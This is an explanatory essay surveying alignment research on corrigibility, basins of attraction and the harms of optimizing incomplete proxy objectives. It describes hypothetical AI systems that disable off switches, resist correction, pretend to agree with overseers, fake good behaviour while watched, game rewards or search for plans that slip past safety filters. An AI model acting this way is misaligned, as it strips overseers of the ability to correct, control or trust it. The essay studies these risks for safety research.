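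An AI of this kind might have some desire for power and still not act on it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that at least one of an AI's many strange preferences will probably be impossible to satisfy fully, so the AI will always have a use for more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that this gives the AI a reason to take over but doesn't show that the reason outweighs its others. The AI might be fairly content with its permitted options, averse to the methods a takeover requires, or worried about failing. These considerations matter little if takeover is easy and certain to work, but they could matter a great deal if people have blocked most ways of doing it.

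Carlsmith calls a situation a dangerous input if it gives the AI a real chance of going rogue successfully. To be safe, the AI must either follow its instructions on the dangerous inputs it actually meets or fail in a way that isn't catastrophic. It may behave oddly in situations that never arise. Showing that its motives are strange, or differ from human ones in some cases, therefore does not show that it does not meet this standard.

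Carlsmith's main comparison is with image classifiers. They recognize cats differently from humans, and an attacker can fool them with tiny changes to a picture that would not fool a person. They still do well on many photographs unlike the ones in their training data. Carlsmith likens picking out a cat picture from a set of pictures to picking out, from a set of possible actions, one that fits a common-sense reading of the AI's instructions. If training can produce good results on unfamiliar pictures, he sees no obvious reason why it couldn't do so for unfamiliar actions, provided that the training labels are accurate and the AI is not deceiving its trainers.

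As with Grace's learned faces, recognizing an unusual cat is easier than finding the most catlike image possible. Carlsmith therefore wants the AI to use its concepts of honesty and obedience as filters, rejecting actions that fail and choosing among the rest on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest action imaginable. To illustrate how this might tolerate imperfect concepts, he describes an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs elsewhere. Two people's concepts of honesty also differ slightly, and this alone is little reason to expect one to betray a trust that the other would keep.

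The comparison makes the position plausible but leaves out two things. An error rate that is excellent for sorting photographs could be disastrous for an AI able to do irreparable harm, and Carlsmith agrees that the standard must be far higher. Also, people don't usually pick photographs because a classifier gets them wrong, but an AI planning how to achieve a difficult goal might search for plans that its own filter misjudges.

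### The nearest unblocked strategy

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes how this could happen. When designers add a penalty to rule out a system's preferred plan, its next-best plan may be the one most similar to the original that avoids the penalty. If they forbid an AI to make people happy with heroin, it will probably choose another drug or trick with much the same effect. Businesses do something similar when they respond to a ban on a profitable practice by switching to one that barely complies with the letter of the law.

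The problem arises only when a system searches for plans by their results, the setting has too many similar plans for anyone to list, and the objective does not fully capture what people value. In noughts and crosses, designers who forbid the centre square can check that no other square has the same strategic role. A chess program can search far more positions than people can examine, but its definition of winning is exact, so nobody has to keep patching that definition. *Nearest unblocked strategy* recommends limiting an AI to approved kinds of plan, because a list of forbidden ones will always have gaps.

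A filter is more likely to fail when an AI has more harmful routes to its goal. Suppose the filter misses one harmful plan in 1,000, and its mistakes are independent. If three harmful plans would serve the AI's goal, there is about a 0.3% chance that at least one gets past the filter. With 1,000 such plans the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 it is over 99.9%. If any of these plans can get past the filter, an AI that searches thoroughly will find it.

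Carlsmith regards this as perhaps the most central worry about his approach. One reply is that people can use security and monitoring to reduce the number of routes to power, which leaves fewer for the filter to catch. Another is that an AI that understands human concepts might follow a general instruction to behave corrigibly instead of a list of prohibitions, and other AIs could search the instructions for loopholes beforehand. He adds that if there are enough easy routes to power, even an AI with ideal human scruples could find a way to take over without violating any of them, so making its motives more human would not solve the problem.

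The strength of the AI's scruples matters as well as their content. If its aversion to lying is too weak, a large enough gain will outweigh it. If the aversion is absolute, the AI may become so preoccupied with avoiding any chance of lying that it is useless. Carlsmith expects designers to need a finite weight in between, which is a little like setting q, but he offers no method for finding it.

A reader who commented on his essay thought it was a mistake to have an AI's goals compete with its scruples. As the reader understood the term, corrigibility originally meant a property that avoids this conflict. The reader would prefer an AI whose main goal is to keep its overseers in control, so that its planning supports safety.

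### Yudkowsky and Soares on corrigible AI

Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer corrigible AI to a Sovereign as a near-term aim, but they expect attempts to build it to fail. Their basic reason is that having power and avoiding shutdown are useful for almost any long-term goal, which is why Yudkowsky calls takeover a "convergent incentive".

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) studied the problem for agents that maximize a utility function, a single score for how things turn out. In an invented example, an agent gets 10 points for finishing a task and none for being shut down, so it has a reason to disable its off switch. If shutdown is worth 12 points instead, the agent has a reason to press the switch itself. Setting both to exactly 10 removes both reasons, but the agent then has no reason to spend effort keeping the switch working.

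Yudkowsky also argues that powerful agents will behave as if they maximize one consistent utility function, because others could exploit an agent that did not by offering it a series of trades, each of which it prefers, that leaves it where it started but poorer. Carlsmith doubts that this rules out the motives he has in mind. An agent that cares each day about not lying that day can have consistent preferences on any given day, even though they change from one day to the next. The theorems behind Yudkowsky's argument don't deal with time, so they don't rule out this change. Where inconsistency does harm an agent, the harm may be too small to matter much.

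A less formal worry is that obedience may be unnatural for a very capable mind. Such a mind might strongly tend to pursue its own ends, so training it to accept being shut down or altered would mean working against that tendency indefinitely. Carlsmith takes this worry seriously but regards it largely as a restatement of the argument that power is useful for most goals.

Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence also comes from experience. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a post about the online resources for their book, mentions a sentence from an earlier draft saying that the real reason for their confidence was the technical intuitions they gained from this work. Outsiders cannot easily assess those intuitions. Repeated failure to find a suitable utility function is good evidence that one approach is hard, but weaker evidence about systems that learn to follow instructions from examples.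 Evidence from trained models is also open to dispute. A reply to the post notes that one apparent case of resistance to shutdown turned out to be confusion about the task.

### The first critical try

However good the training, people cannot directly test whether an AI would refuse a real chance to take over, because if it accepts, they may not get another attempt. In an earlier essay, *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Training in situations where the AI can do no great harm must teach it to behave well in situations where it can. He observes that people sometimes manage comparable things. Engineers landed astronauts on the moon at the first attempt, and he is confident that his best friend, who has never had the chance to kill him, would not take it.

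AI adds difficulties that those cases lack. Trainers may be unable to judge complicated work or see how the system reaches its decisions, and the system may behave well only because it predicts that misbehaviour would fail. A reader of the 2025 essay illustrates this last point with an AI that cares only about reward. It would work well while people could control it, so they could infer little from its good behaviour about what it would do once they lost control.

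In Carlsmith's plan, developers get the AI to follow instructions in safe situations, check that it isn't faking, study how its behaviour carries over to new situations until they can predict it, and write instructions that clearly exclude going rogue. He thinks writing the instructions may be comparatively easy. Checking for faking and predicting behaviour in new situations are harder, and strange motives make both harder still, because it is more difficult to predict how the AI will apply them.

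Yudkowsky and Soares write that a superintelligence would "constantly be in situations that are radically unlike its training environment", because its intelligence would give it so many new options. They compare this with evolution, which gave people desires that once led to children but now often do not, because people have invented contraception. The difference between what people desired and what evolution selected for had mattered little in practice until new technology exposed it, and no deception was involved.

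Carlsmith's best reply is that developers have some control over how much an AI's situation changes between training and its first chance to do serious harm. They could raise its capabilities only while it has no dangerous options, then test it thoroughly at that level before giving it more freedom. They could also keep training it during use by checking a random sample of its work, so that even the AI might be unable to tell which tasks will be checked. Neither measure helps if the AI is already faking good behaviour, or if it becomes much more capable in the middle of a dangerous task. But they weaken the assumption that the first real test must come in a situation quite unlike any in training.

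### Pressure to build stronger optimizers

Both versions of this position require developers to give something up. A company that uses a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may lose business to one that uses q = 0.0001 and accepts a limit on hidden harm that is 100 times higher. An AI that refuses to break the law will, other things equal, make less money than one that breaks it without getting caught. Buyers also want AIs that can pursue a result for months or years, and Carlsmith takes this demand more seriously than any other reason to expect AIs with ambitious long-term goals.

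He sees some limits to the pressure. A business may want a ten-year plan, but few customers will pay for an AI that tries to optimize the future of the universe. Customers will pay for one that follows instructions, including instructions not to do certain things. AIs with short-term goals could also do much useful work, such as monitoring other AIs or helping with safety research. But he concedes that some AIs will need to pursue long-term results and so will have some reason to seek power. A reader adds that even if careful developers succeed, someone else might build a dangerous optimizer, and the careful developers could be tempted to build a powerful AI to prevent that.

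Carlsmith would rely on this approach only for a time. He is most hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, which people could still restrict and whose work they could still check. He wants to use these AIs to find better ways of making later systems safe. Trusting AIs much smarter than people to turn down power, when nobody understands their motives, seems extremely dangerous to him even if it might work.

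## The view that a rough objective will do if its errors get corrected

Limiting how hard an AI searches, or relying on its scruples, does not reduce the error in its objective. Other researchers can accept a sizeable initial error because they expect it to shrink. Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, made the best-known argument for this in *Corrigibility* (2017), an essay with the same title as an earlier paper by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues. He thinks designers can reach acceptable outcomes from a wide range of imperfect starting points.

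Mathematicians call such a region a basin of attraction. It is the set of starting points from which a system ends up in the same final state, as the Santa Fe Institute's *Basins with Tentacles* explains. A swinging pendulum comes to rest at its lowest point wherever it starts, so that point's basin includes every position.

### Christiano's argument

An agent usually has a reason to keep its current goal. A machine that wants paperclips will build successors that want paperclips, so if its designers wanted staples, every later generation inherits the mistake. Christiano's agent instead wants what its overseer wants. Suppose it wrongly believes the overseer likes long reports. It will write long reports for a while, but it also knows the overseer would rather have an assistant without such false beliefs. It can work this out while knowing very little about the overseer. It therefore has a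 reason to ask, to accept correction, and to build successors that understand the overseer better than it does.

Christiano uses "corrigible" broadly, for an AI that helps people find out whether they built the right system, fix its mistakes, avoid unpleasant surprises and stay in control of their resources. He expects this behaviour from "act-based" agents, which follow the overseer's short-term preferences. Such an agent stops when somebody presses the off button because the overseer prefers that it stop. Designers therefore don't have to balance the rewards for working and for shutting down, as they would with an agent that maximizes a utility function.

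The argument doesn't cover an agent that has its own long-term values and accepts correction only because doing so serves those values. Christiano thinks a slight difference between that agent's values and the overseer's would make them adversaries. His view of such agents is close to Yudkowsky's, and he avoids the fragility argument only by proposing an agent with a different kind of aim.

An act-based agent must predict what its overseer would object to. Christiano thinks even a crude model of people is enough to predict that they don't want the agent to lie to them. Yudkowsky suggested that this prediction seems easy only from a human point of view. Christiano answered that judging whether a plan would mislead somebody is much simpler than inventing such a plan, so an agent clever enough to deceive should also be able to tell that it is deceiving. He expects these predictions to improve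 as agents get smarter. But he was mostly discussing situations like those in training. For unfamiliar situations, he suggested adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a system fail and train it on them. He conceded that learned corrigibility could fail in such situations.

Christiano compares the usual picture of alignment to walking along a balance beam, where any slip means a fall, and his own to walking along the bottom of a ravine. He admits that this is a simplification, because some tiny changes to a mind would still make it stop being corrigible. Designers therefore have to build agents for which errors of that kind are unlikely. He calls the argument "not at all formal".

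### Corrigibility, human values and ordinary repair

In *0. CAST* (2024), MIRI researcher Max Harms proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal, an approach he calls CAST (corrigibility as singular target). He disagrees with Christiano, who expects corrigibility to follow from satisfying people's short-term preferences. Harms worries that an agent might misjudge those preferences, for example by giving happiness too much weight, and then hide the flaw because revealing it would make people less happy. He also thinks it risky to train an AI to be both corrigible and ethical, because a crude version of ethics could give it a reason to resist correction.

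Harms regards corrigibility as one simple property that underlies obedience, caution, openness and willingness to shut down. In his view, almost any other useful goal gives an AI a reason to protect that goal from change, whereas an almost corrigible AI should help its makers make it fully corrigible, provided they understand corrigibility and want more of it. But he also says that learning to be competent involves learning to protect oneself from interference, which might make an AI less corrigible as it improves. He did not know which effect would be stronger.

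In November 2025 Harms added a warning that the basin picture leaves out a difficulty. Two systems might behave almost equally corrigibly yet need very different designs, so developers whose system behaves almost as they intend may find that no small change to its design closes the gap. He also withdrew a mathematical measure of corrigibility he had proposed, because an agent that maximized it could have had a reason to ruin the world.

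Roger Dearnaley claims that there is a basin around human values themselves. His starting point is value learning, in which an AI treats human values as something it doesn't fully know and keeps investigating them. A commenter on Christiano's essay describes how such an AI would regard its own off switch. The switch is a valuable sensor, because someone who presses it probably believes the AI is making a serious mistake. In *Alignment has a Basin of Attraction*, Dearnaley argues that designers don't even have to build value learning in. A capable AI with roughly human values could work out for itself that it needs to learn them better, if it grasped four things:

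- Fallible people made its objective, so the objective may be wrong. Consulting that objective about whether to change it is useless, because it will always favour itself.
- People would want its objective to match theirs.
- A constructed object ought to do what its makers intended, so any mismatch is a design fault.
- It should put people's wishes before its own.

Dearnaley's own version of this list is only 231 words long, and he calls the basin "moderately large". He thinks designers would miss it only if they made a mistake as bad as leaving the wings off an aeroplane. A reader of *Alignment has a basin of attraction* asked whether mistakes that bad might be normal for a first attempt.

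Dearnaley's longer *Requirements for a basin of attraction to alignment* adds that the AI must stay willing to revise its objective, aim the revisions at what people want, and make net progress without leaving the basin. He acknowledges that the AI must already care what people want before this can start. He also warns that a model trained on human writing may think of itself as a human would, and so be self-interested.

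Getting the AI to care is the hard part, since most of the other requirements are knowledge. Dearnaley put some of these questions to GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, and took its reassuring answers as a sign that it was already inside the basin. But the answers show only that the model could state the argument, and a system with the goal of making paperclips could state it equally well. Dearnaley also counts an error as corrected if the AI discovers it only after wiping out humanity and then recreates people, so a basin in that sense might do little to protect anyone alive today.

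When many developers say that errors will get corrected, they mean only that they will test or release a system, find faults and fix them, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the update that made ChatGPT flatter users after a few days. This can work even if the AI has no desire to be corrected, but people must notice the faults before the harm is irreparable, and the system must not resist the repair. People won't notice a fault in time if it would show only when an AI had a real chance to seize power. Jeremy Gillen, in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, expects repeated testing to miss the important problems.

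### A small model of correction

An invented model makes the idea of a basin more exact. Call the size of an error e. Each round of correction removes a share c of it, while new training, new tasks or new technology add an amount n:

next e = (1 − c) × e + n

The error e stops changing when the amount each round removes, c × e, equals the amount it adds, n, which happens at e = n/c. With c = 0.3 and n = 0.05, the error settles at about 0.17 wherever it starts. If no one can detect an error, c is zero and the error grows by 0.05 every round.

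| Round | Detectable error, starting at 1.0 | Detectable error, starting at 0 | Undetectable error, starting at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1.00 |

After 20 rounds, the undetectable error that began at zero is about six times as large as the detectable one that began at 1.0. By then the size of the original error has almost no influence, and the result depends on whether people can find the error and how fast new errors arrive. Correction never brings the error to zero as long as n is positive, and whether 0.17 is small enough depends on how hard the AI optimizes the resulting objective. These numbers are made up, and only experiments on trained models can establish the real values of c and n. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* includes a related theorem about updating a proxy as the world changes.

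With a constant c, the error settles at the same value wherever it starts, as with the pendulum. A more realistic basin has an edge, because an AI whose objective is too far off may resist correction. Suppose c is 0.3 while the error is below some limit and zero above it. If the limit is 1, the basin is broad, and an error that has settled at 0.17 stays inside unless a single round adds more than about 0.88. If the limit is 0.2, the basin is thin. One round that adds 0.1 instead of 0.05 takes the error to 0.22, and correction stops. If the limit is 0.1, there is no basin, because even an objective that starts with no error passes the limit within three rounds.

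Menck, Heitzig and colleagues draw a similar distinction for systems such as power grids and the Amazon rainforest in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*. The usual stability test covers only conditions very close to the desired state, so it reveals little about larger disturbances. They therefore use a measure related to the volume of the whole basin.

An objective can be wrong in many ways, and each kind of error may have its own c and edge, so a basin can be broad in most directions and narrow in a few. For example, an AI might recover from a badly wrong idea of how long reports should be but never from a slightly wrong idea of who its overseer is.

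### Overseers with distorted preferences

Christiano's argument takes the overseer's preferences as the standard. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about AI and philosophy, questioned this in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022). He thinks people can be wrong about their own values. They may give too much weight to the ideology of their time, avoid arguments against their moral beliefs, or prefer advisers who agree with them. They may also be careless about the strange experiences and changes to their own minds that powerful AI would make possible.

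Dai treats the overseer and the AI together as one agent, whose values are a distorted version of the overseer's true ones. Even a perfectly corrigible AI only brings this pair to the values the overseer holds now. For the pair to improve from there, people with distorted values must tend to correct them, so there must also be a basin of attraction around their true values. Corrigible AI is safe only if that basin exists, but in that case an AI that had learned human values directly and got them slightly wrong might end up in the right place too, and corrigibility would lose its special advantage. Dai concludes that he and others persuaded by Christiano should perhaps pay more attention to other approaches.

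The point about safety is stronger than the point about other approaches. If people tend to correct their values, they probably do it through habits such as doubting, arguing and listening to others. An imperfect copy of human values might lack those habits, and a machine with that copy would then not correct its values as people do.

Abram Demski, who cowrote *Embedded Agency*, guessed in reply that the basins around corrigibility and around human values are both thick in some dimensions and very thin in others. Specific moral beliefs are easy to get wrong, but broad principles of learning and thinking are less so, and a system that began with good enough principles could remove its mistakes faster than it introduced new ones. In the model's terms, c × e would stay larger than n until the error was small. Demski thought this would work if people were appropriately careful. Dai doubted they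 would be, since by his generous estimate only the equivalent of three people were working full-time on the relevant philosophical questions.

Another participant in the discussion thought that distorted preferences are a catastrophe only if something makes them permanent. A corrigible AI would leave people free to change their minds, whereas an AI that learns values and acts on its best guess may lock that guess in. Dai disagreed, because an overseer who dislikes doubt could also lock in wrong preferences with a corrigible AI. He thought some kinds of value learning might even be less risky, because developers could examine what the AI had learned about how people want their values to change and, if it was unsafe, try to fix it.

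Repeated correction may also have several stable end points. People shape the AI through their corrections, the AI shapes the society in which the next generation grows up, and that generation makes the next corrections. One commenter on Dai's post would find it astonishing if this process had only one possible result over several generations. Each step could seem reasonable to the people living through it, but the result could still be terrible, such as a population that wants only electrical stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres. When two paths diverge, the commenter would favour the one on which people could still survive as hunter-gatherers. This test would rule out the pleasure-seekers, but probably not a healthy, capable but cruel society.

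Others were less troubled. One thought the end points might differ slightly but all be acceptable. Another doubted that "true values" means anything except the values that careful reflection tends to converge on. If so, an overseer whose reflection doesn't converge has no true values, and Dai's question has no definite answer in that case.

A defender of Christiano compared two lines of self-improving AIs. In an ordinary line, each generation tries to preserve the previous generation's values, so errors can build up. In a corrigible line, every generation looks to the same people for guidance, so the line would go wrong only if each successor misread those people in the same way or if the AIs changed what people wanted. This is a good answer to the worry about copying errors, but changes in what people want still make several end points possible. The defender also expected a powerful AI to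 see past its overseers' shallow preferences to their deeper ones. That would help with Dai's problem, though an AI that acted on the deeper preferences against its overseers' instructions would no longer be corrigible in the ordinary sense.

### Whether the desire for correction would last

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, raised a different doubt in 2020. An AI changes in an enormous number of ways as it learns and reflects, and its corrigibility is stable only if something corrects it whichever way it drifts. Byrnes thought that a claim with a million parts was unlikely to hold in every part. For example, if there are a million independent kinds of drift and each has a 99.9999% chance of correcting itself, the chance that all of them do is about 37%.

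Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that the same reasoning would show AIs are unlikely to be risky or powerful. He thought the parts of the claim were not independent, because the same reason supports them all: an intelligent agent that wants to be corrigible will avoid changes that would make it less corrigible. Another participant compared this to refusing a pill that would make you slightly more willing to murder people.

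Byrnes answered that training reliably preserves a property only when it measures that property. A system trained to predict keeps improving because training penalizes every wrong prediction. Nobody has a similar measure of corrigibility, and a deceptive AI can take the same actions as a corrigible one. The AI therefore has to monitor itself, and drift can weaken the monitoring, the desire to be corrigible, or the AI's understanding of corrigibility. In the model, this drift lowers c. Unlike someone who knows what a pill will do, an AI cannot know how a new idea will affect its goals until it has had the idea, and by then it may not want its old goals back.

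He illustrated this with an AI that tends to adopt its overseer's attitudes. It learns how much she loves her best friend and begins to care about the friend too. It then resolves to obey the overseer in everything unless she someday tries to hurt the friend. That may never happen, but the AI now has a reason to preserve the exception, so it may pretend to agree if she tells it to obey her without exceptions.

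Even if a fully corrigible AI stayed that way, a nearly corrigible one might not become fully corrigible. Shah expected an intelligent agent with a 95% correct definition of corrigibility to help people reach the complete one. Byrnes imagined an AI that always does what its supervisor wants, except that it won't cause the extinction of Amazonian frogs. It might seem more than 99.9% corrigible, because the exception would almost never matter, but it would resist any attempt to remove the exception. A more hopeful participant described an AI that follows instructions only when people ask politely. People could fix that flaw by politely asking it to follow all instructions.

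These examples differ in whether the flaw gives the AI something to defend. The politeness condition is only a rule about how to ask, whereas the AI wants the frogs to survive. If this is right, how broad the basin is depends less on how many flaws an AI has than on whether any of them is a goal in its own right, which is also why Harms wants corrigibility to be the only goal.

Byrnes and Shah agreed that any kind of goal can drift, not just corrigibility. Shah usually thinks of drift as a failure of ability, which more intelligent agents should be better at avoiding. Byrnes worried that an AI might become capable enough to be dangerous before it could keep its goals stable. He thought an unchanging part of the system, or a saved earlier version, might be able to check later versions and reverse harmful changes, but he did not know whether this would work.

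## Does optimizing an incomplete objective always end badly?

How much harm an objective does before anyone corrects it depends partly on the kind of flaw it has. The simplest kind to study is an omission, where the objective leaves out something people value. The best-known mathematical treatment is *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. They prove that under certain conditions, optimizing any incomplete objective eventually does unlimited harm, and they describe ways to still get good results from one.

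### A world with a limited budget

The model describes a state of the world by L numbers, one for each attribute that people value. More of any attribute makes people better off but uses more resources, and a state is feasible only if its total resource use stays within a limit. Each attribute has a minimum value. The proxy leaves out at least one attribute and rises with each one it includes. A machine moves the world through feasible states towards the highest proxy score it can reach.

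If the world settles in a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the machine could lower it slightly without reducing the proxy score and use the freed resources for something the proxy includes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a system that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and because attention and screen space are limited, the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is harder still. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

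Suppose every floor is zero. The best feasible state has 5 of each attribute and a true utility of 20. The table shows how the system changes from an invented starting point with high diversity and well-being.

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 3.74 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
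| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system uses spare resources and everyone gains. Later it takes resources from diversity and well-being, and gaining the last 0.14 points of proxy score lowers true utility by nearly 1.9 points. But the regret is only 5.9, because the neglected attributes cannot fall below zero. If the system had started with 1, 1, 5 and 5, a total of 12, fully optimizing the same proxy would have left people better off.

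### When the loss has no limit

The paper's main result, Theorem 2, concerns worlds where neglected attributes can fall much further. Choose any level of true utility, however low, and call a state acceptable if it is within the budget and at least that good. The theorem requires the set of acceptable states to be compact for every level. This means that the set contains its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction, so a large enough change of any kind either breaks the budget or makes the world unacceptable. (The floors play no part in this condition.)

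If the condition holds, then for any level of true utility, any incomplete proxy and any attribute it omits, there is a floor low enough that optimizing the proxy brings true utility to that level or below. If the condition fails, the machine can maximize at least one incomplete proxy while still returning repeatedly to acceptable states.

The proof of the harmful direction starts from the acceptable state with the highest proxy score, which exists because the acceptable states form a compact set. From there, the machine can lower an omitted attribute and use the freed resources to raise an included one, but only if the omitted attribute's floor is low enough. The new state scores higher than any acceptable state, so it is unacceptable. A machine that keeps approaching the highest feasible score therefore has to leave the acceptable states.

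The recommender example cannot illustrate an unlimited loss. The square of −5 is the same as the square of 5, so pushing well-being below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. The philosopher Sven Neth gives a better example in *Against Proxy Optimization*. People value happiness, x, and beauty, y, and true utility is x + y. The budget requires 2ˣ + 2ʸ to be at most 20, and the proxy includes only happiness. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a true utility of 6.64. If beauty cannot fall below zero, the machine removes all beauty and raises happiness to 4.25, so true utility is still 4.25. If beauty can fall to −10, true utility ends at about −5.7, and if it can fall to −100, at about −95.7. In both cases happiness rises only to 4.32. The machine gives up all this beauty for 0.07 more happiness because the proxy gives beauty no weight.

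For any fixed floor, then, the loss is finite. It grows without limit only as the floor drops without limit.

The condition also rules out worlds where an omission is harmless. Suppose the budget limits x + y to 5, and true utility is x + 2y. Optimizing a proxy that includes only y replaces units of x with units of y, and each replacement raises true utility by 1. Optimizing a proxy that includes only x does the reverse, and each replacement lowers true utility by 1. If y has no lower bound, this loss has no limit. So a particular omission can be very harmful even where the theorem doesn't apply.

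Neth has two objections to using the theorem as a general account of why proxies fail. First, the theorem doesn't show that real floors are low enough for optimization to make things worse. Second, its condition cannot hold if there is any limit to how bad the world can get, because every feasible state would then count as acceptable at a low enough level. The condition would therefore exclude many reasonable views of value, even though proxies can plainly fail in a world with a worst possible outcome.

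He proposes a simpler test. Some omitted attribute must start above its floor, and every feasible state in which it reaches the floor must be worse than the starting state. If both conditions hold, optimization that runs to completion will leave people worse off than they were. In the recommender example, no state without well-being is worth more than about 17.3, so any starting state worth more than that meets the test. The test is nearly circular, but it is easier to apply to a real case than checking for compactness. For instance, people can ask whether any amount of extra revenue would make up for losing community well-being altogether. Neither result shows how soon the harm would come.

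### Protecting what the proxy omits

One remedy is to make the machine hold the omitted attributes constant. Every gain in the proxy's score is then a gain in true utility, provided the proxy values the included attributes correctly given the current levels of the others. In the recommender example, holding diversity and well-being at 6 lets revenue and engagement rise to 3.74 each, for a true utility of 19.5. In practice, the machine would have to avoid disturbing many things that nobody has listed.

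Another remedy is to update the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the true utility added by a small increase in it, divided by the resources that increase uses. At the start of the table, revenue and engagement have three times the sensitivity of diversity and well-being, so they are the right attributes to include in the proxy. Once all four reach 5, their sensitivities are equal. If the system continued past that point, diversity and well-being would have higher sensitivity, and people would need to switch the proxy to those two.

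Theorem 3 proves that, near the current state, any increase in the score of a proxy made of the most sensitive attributes also increases true utility. The proof assumes that the functions are smooth and that each extra unit of an attribute is never more valuable than the last and never takes fewer resources. It also assumes that the machine is efficient, meaning that it lowers omitted attributes only when this frees resources for the proxy. Without that assumption, the machine might destroy something valuable for a negligible gain, and the policy with the best worst case is to switch it off at once.

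Repeated updates then guarantee steady improvement, as long as each update comes before the machine can leave the region where the current proxy is reliable. A machine that changes the world twice as fast needs updates twice as often. The guarantee ends once any omitted attribute is as sensitive as the included ones.

Combining the two remedies reaches the best state. At each update, people choose the most and least sensitive attributes, and the machine trades between those two while holding the rest fixed. Starting from 2, 2, 6 and 6, the recommender could first balance revenue with diversity, then engagement with well-being. Two more rounds between the remaining unequal pairs would bring all four attributes to 5. Over the four rounds, true utility would rise from 16 to about 18.95, 19.90, 19.95 and then 20.

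Neth objects that anyone who could choose the right attributes would hardly need a proxy. Choosing them requires measuring every attribute and how much it matters, and people often leave attributes out because they are hard to measure. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* describes how parties to a contract sometimes leave gaps for a third party with better information to fill later. An outside evaluator might update a proxy in the same way, but would still need that information.

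Neth suggests the less demanding rule of stopping the machine when things start to get worse. People then need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling, though even this can be hard to tell if harm appears late or has several possible causes. The rule also requires that the machine let people switch it off, and it doesn't guarantee reaching the best state.

### Proxies that give everything some weight

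Theorem 2 applies only when the proxy ignores an attribute completely, but a reward model may give some weight to everything people care about. If the recommender's proxy gave diversity and well-being half the weight of the other two attributes, maximizing it would produce a true utility of 19.0. If it gave them a tenth of the weight, true utility would be 15.5.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, study a similar case, in which an AI agent has partly absorbed the designers' real objective and responds to both that objective and its evaluation. They conclude that the agent puts too little effort into unmeasured qualities, but abandons one entirely only if even the first bit of effort on it is not worthwhile.

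Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as agents get more tools, because each pair of tools can create a new quality to check. Ten tools could mean 55 qualities and twenty could mean 210, so evaluators whose budgets grow steadily would check a shrinking share. Wang and Huang also doubt that a single overall score could solve this, since it gives the agent only one dimension of feedback. But a single number can reflect every relevant quality, as true utility does in the recommender example, and the harder problem is making the score accurate.

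A proxy that includes every attribute people value can still lead to a poor outcome if its weights are badly wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers proxies that rise with every valued attribute but trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. Optimizing such a proxy leads to a state where no attribute can increase unless another decreases, so the worst outcome these proxies could produce is the worst state of this kind. In the recommender example, that state has 10 units of revenue and none of anything else. A proxy that includes all four attributes but gives revenue overwhelming weight would bring true utility close to 10, well below the 14.1 that results from leaving two attributes out.

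Cross and colleagues show that such proxies exist, but they don't show that training is likely to produce them. Modest errors do little harm in this example. If the proxy overrates revenue and engagement by 10%, the system loses only about 0.1% of the possible utility.

An incomplete objective does much more harm in some environments. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe an agent that can reach a valuable goal only by passing through an unpleasant intermediate state. After each success, it returns to an ordinary state and usually waits a long time for another chance. Suppose, for example, that the goal is worth 1,000, the intermediate state −1 and the ordinary state 0, and that the agent has a 1% chance per step of leaving the ordinary state. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average, so repeatedly pursuing the goal earns about 9.8 per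 step.

Now suppose the proxy assigns the correct rewards to the goal and the ordinary state but gives the unpleasant intermediate state a reward of 50. Staying there earns 50 per step on the proxy, while pursuing the goal earns about 10.3. The agent therefore stays there forever, which is the worst possible result. An error of about 5% of the goal's value is enough to cause this because the agent can collect the mistaken reward at every step but can reach the goal only rarely.

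Reward learning could easily produce this kind of error. Someone who dislikes the taste of vegetables may still choose them for health reasons, and a system that learns from that choice may treat eating vegetables as valuable in itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that one common method makes this mistake when people judge short sequences of events by where they lead. Their example is deliberately simple, and they leave open how widely the result applies.

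### Diminishing returns and hedging

Diminishing returns help explain why neglecting an attribute does so much harm. Adding more of an already plentiful attribute gains little, and may not make up for what is lost from a neglected one. For the same reason, an AI that is unsure what people value can provide for many possibilities while giving up only a little value on each. Stuart Armstrong argues in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018) that an AI can avoid the worst results of an incomplete proxy by taking this uncertainty into account.

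In his example, an AI has 1,000 units to invest. It knows five attributes that people value. It also has a list of 1,000 others, of which people value 100, but it does not know which 100. Returns diminish. If an attribute's level is the square root of the investment in it, investing 200 units raises it to only about 14. Under this assumption, three possible objectives give the following results.

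| What the AI maximizes | Each of the 5 known attributes | Each of the 1,000 candidates | Total for the 105 that people value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The known attributes only | 14.1 | 0 | 71 |
| The expected average of all 105 | 8.2 | 0.8 | 122 |
| The expected minimum of all 105 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 105 |

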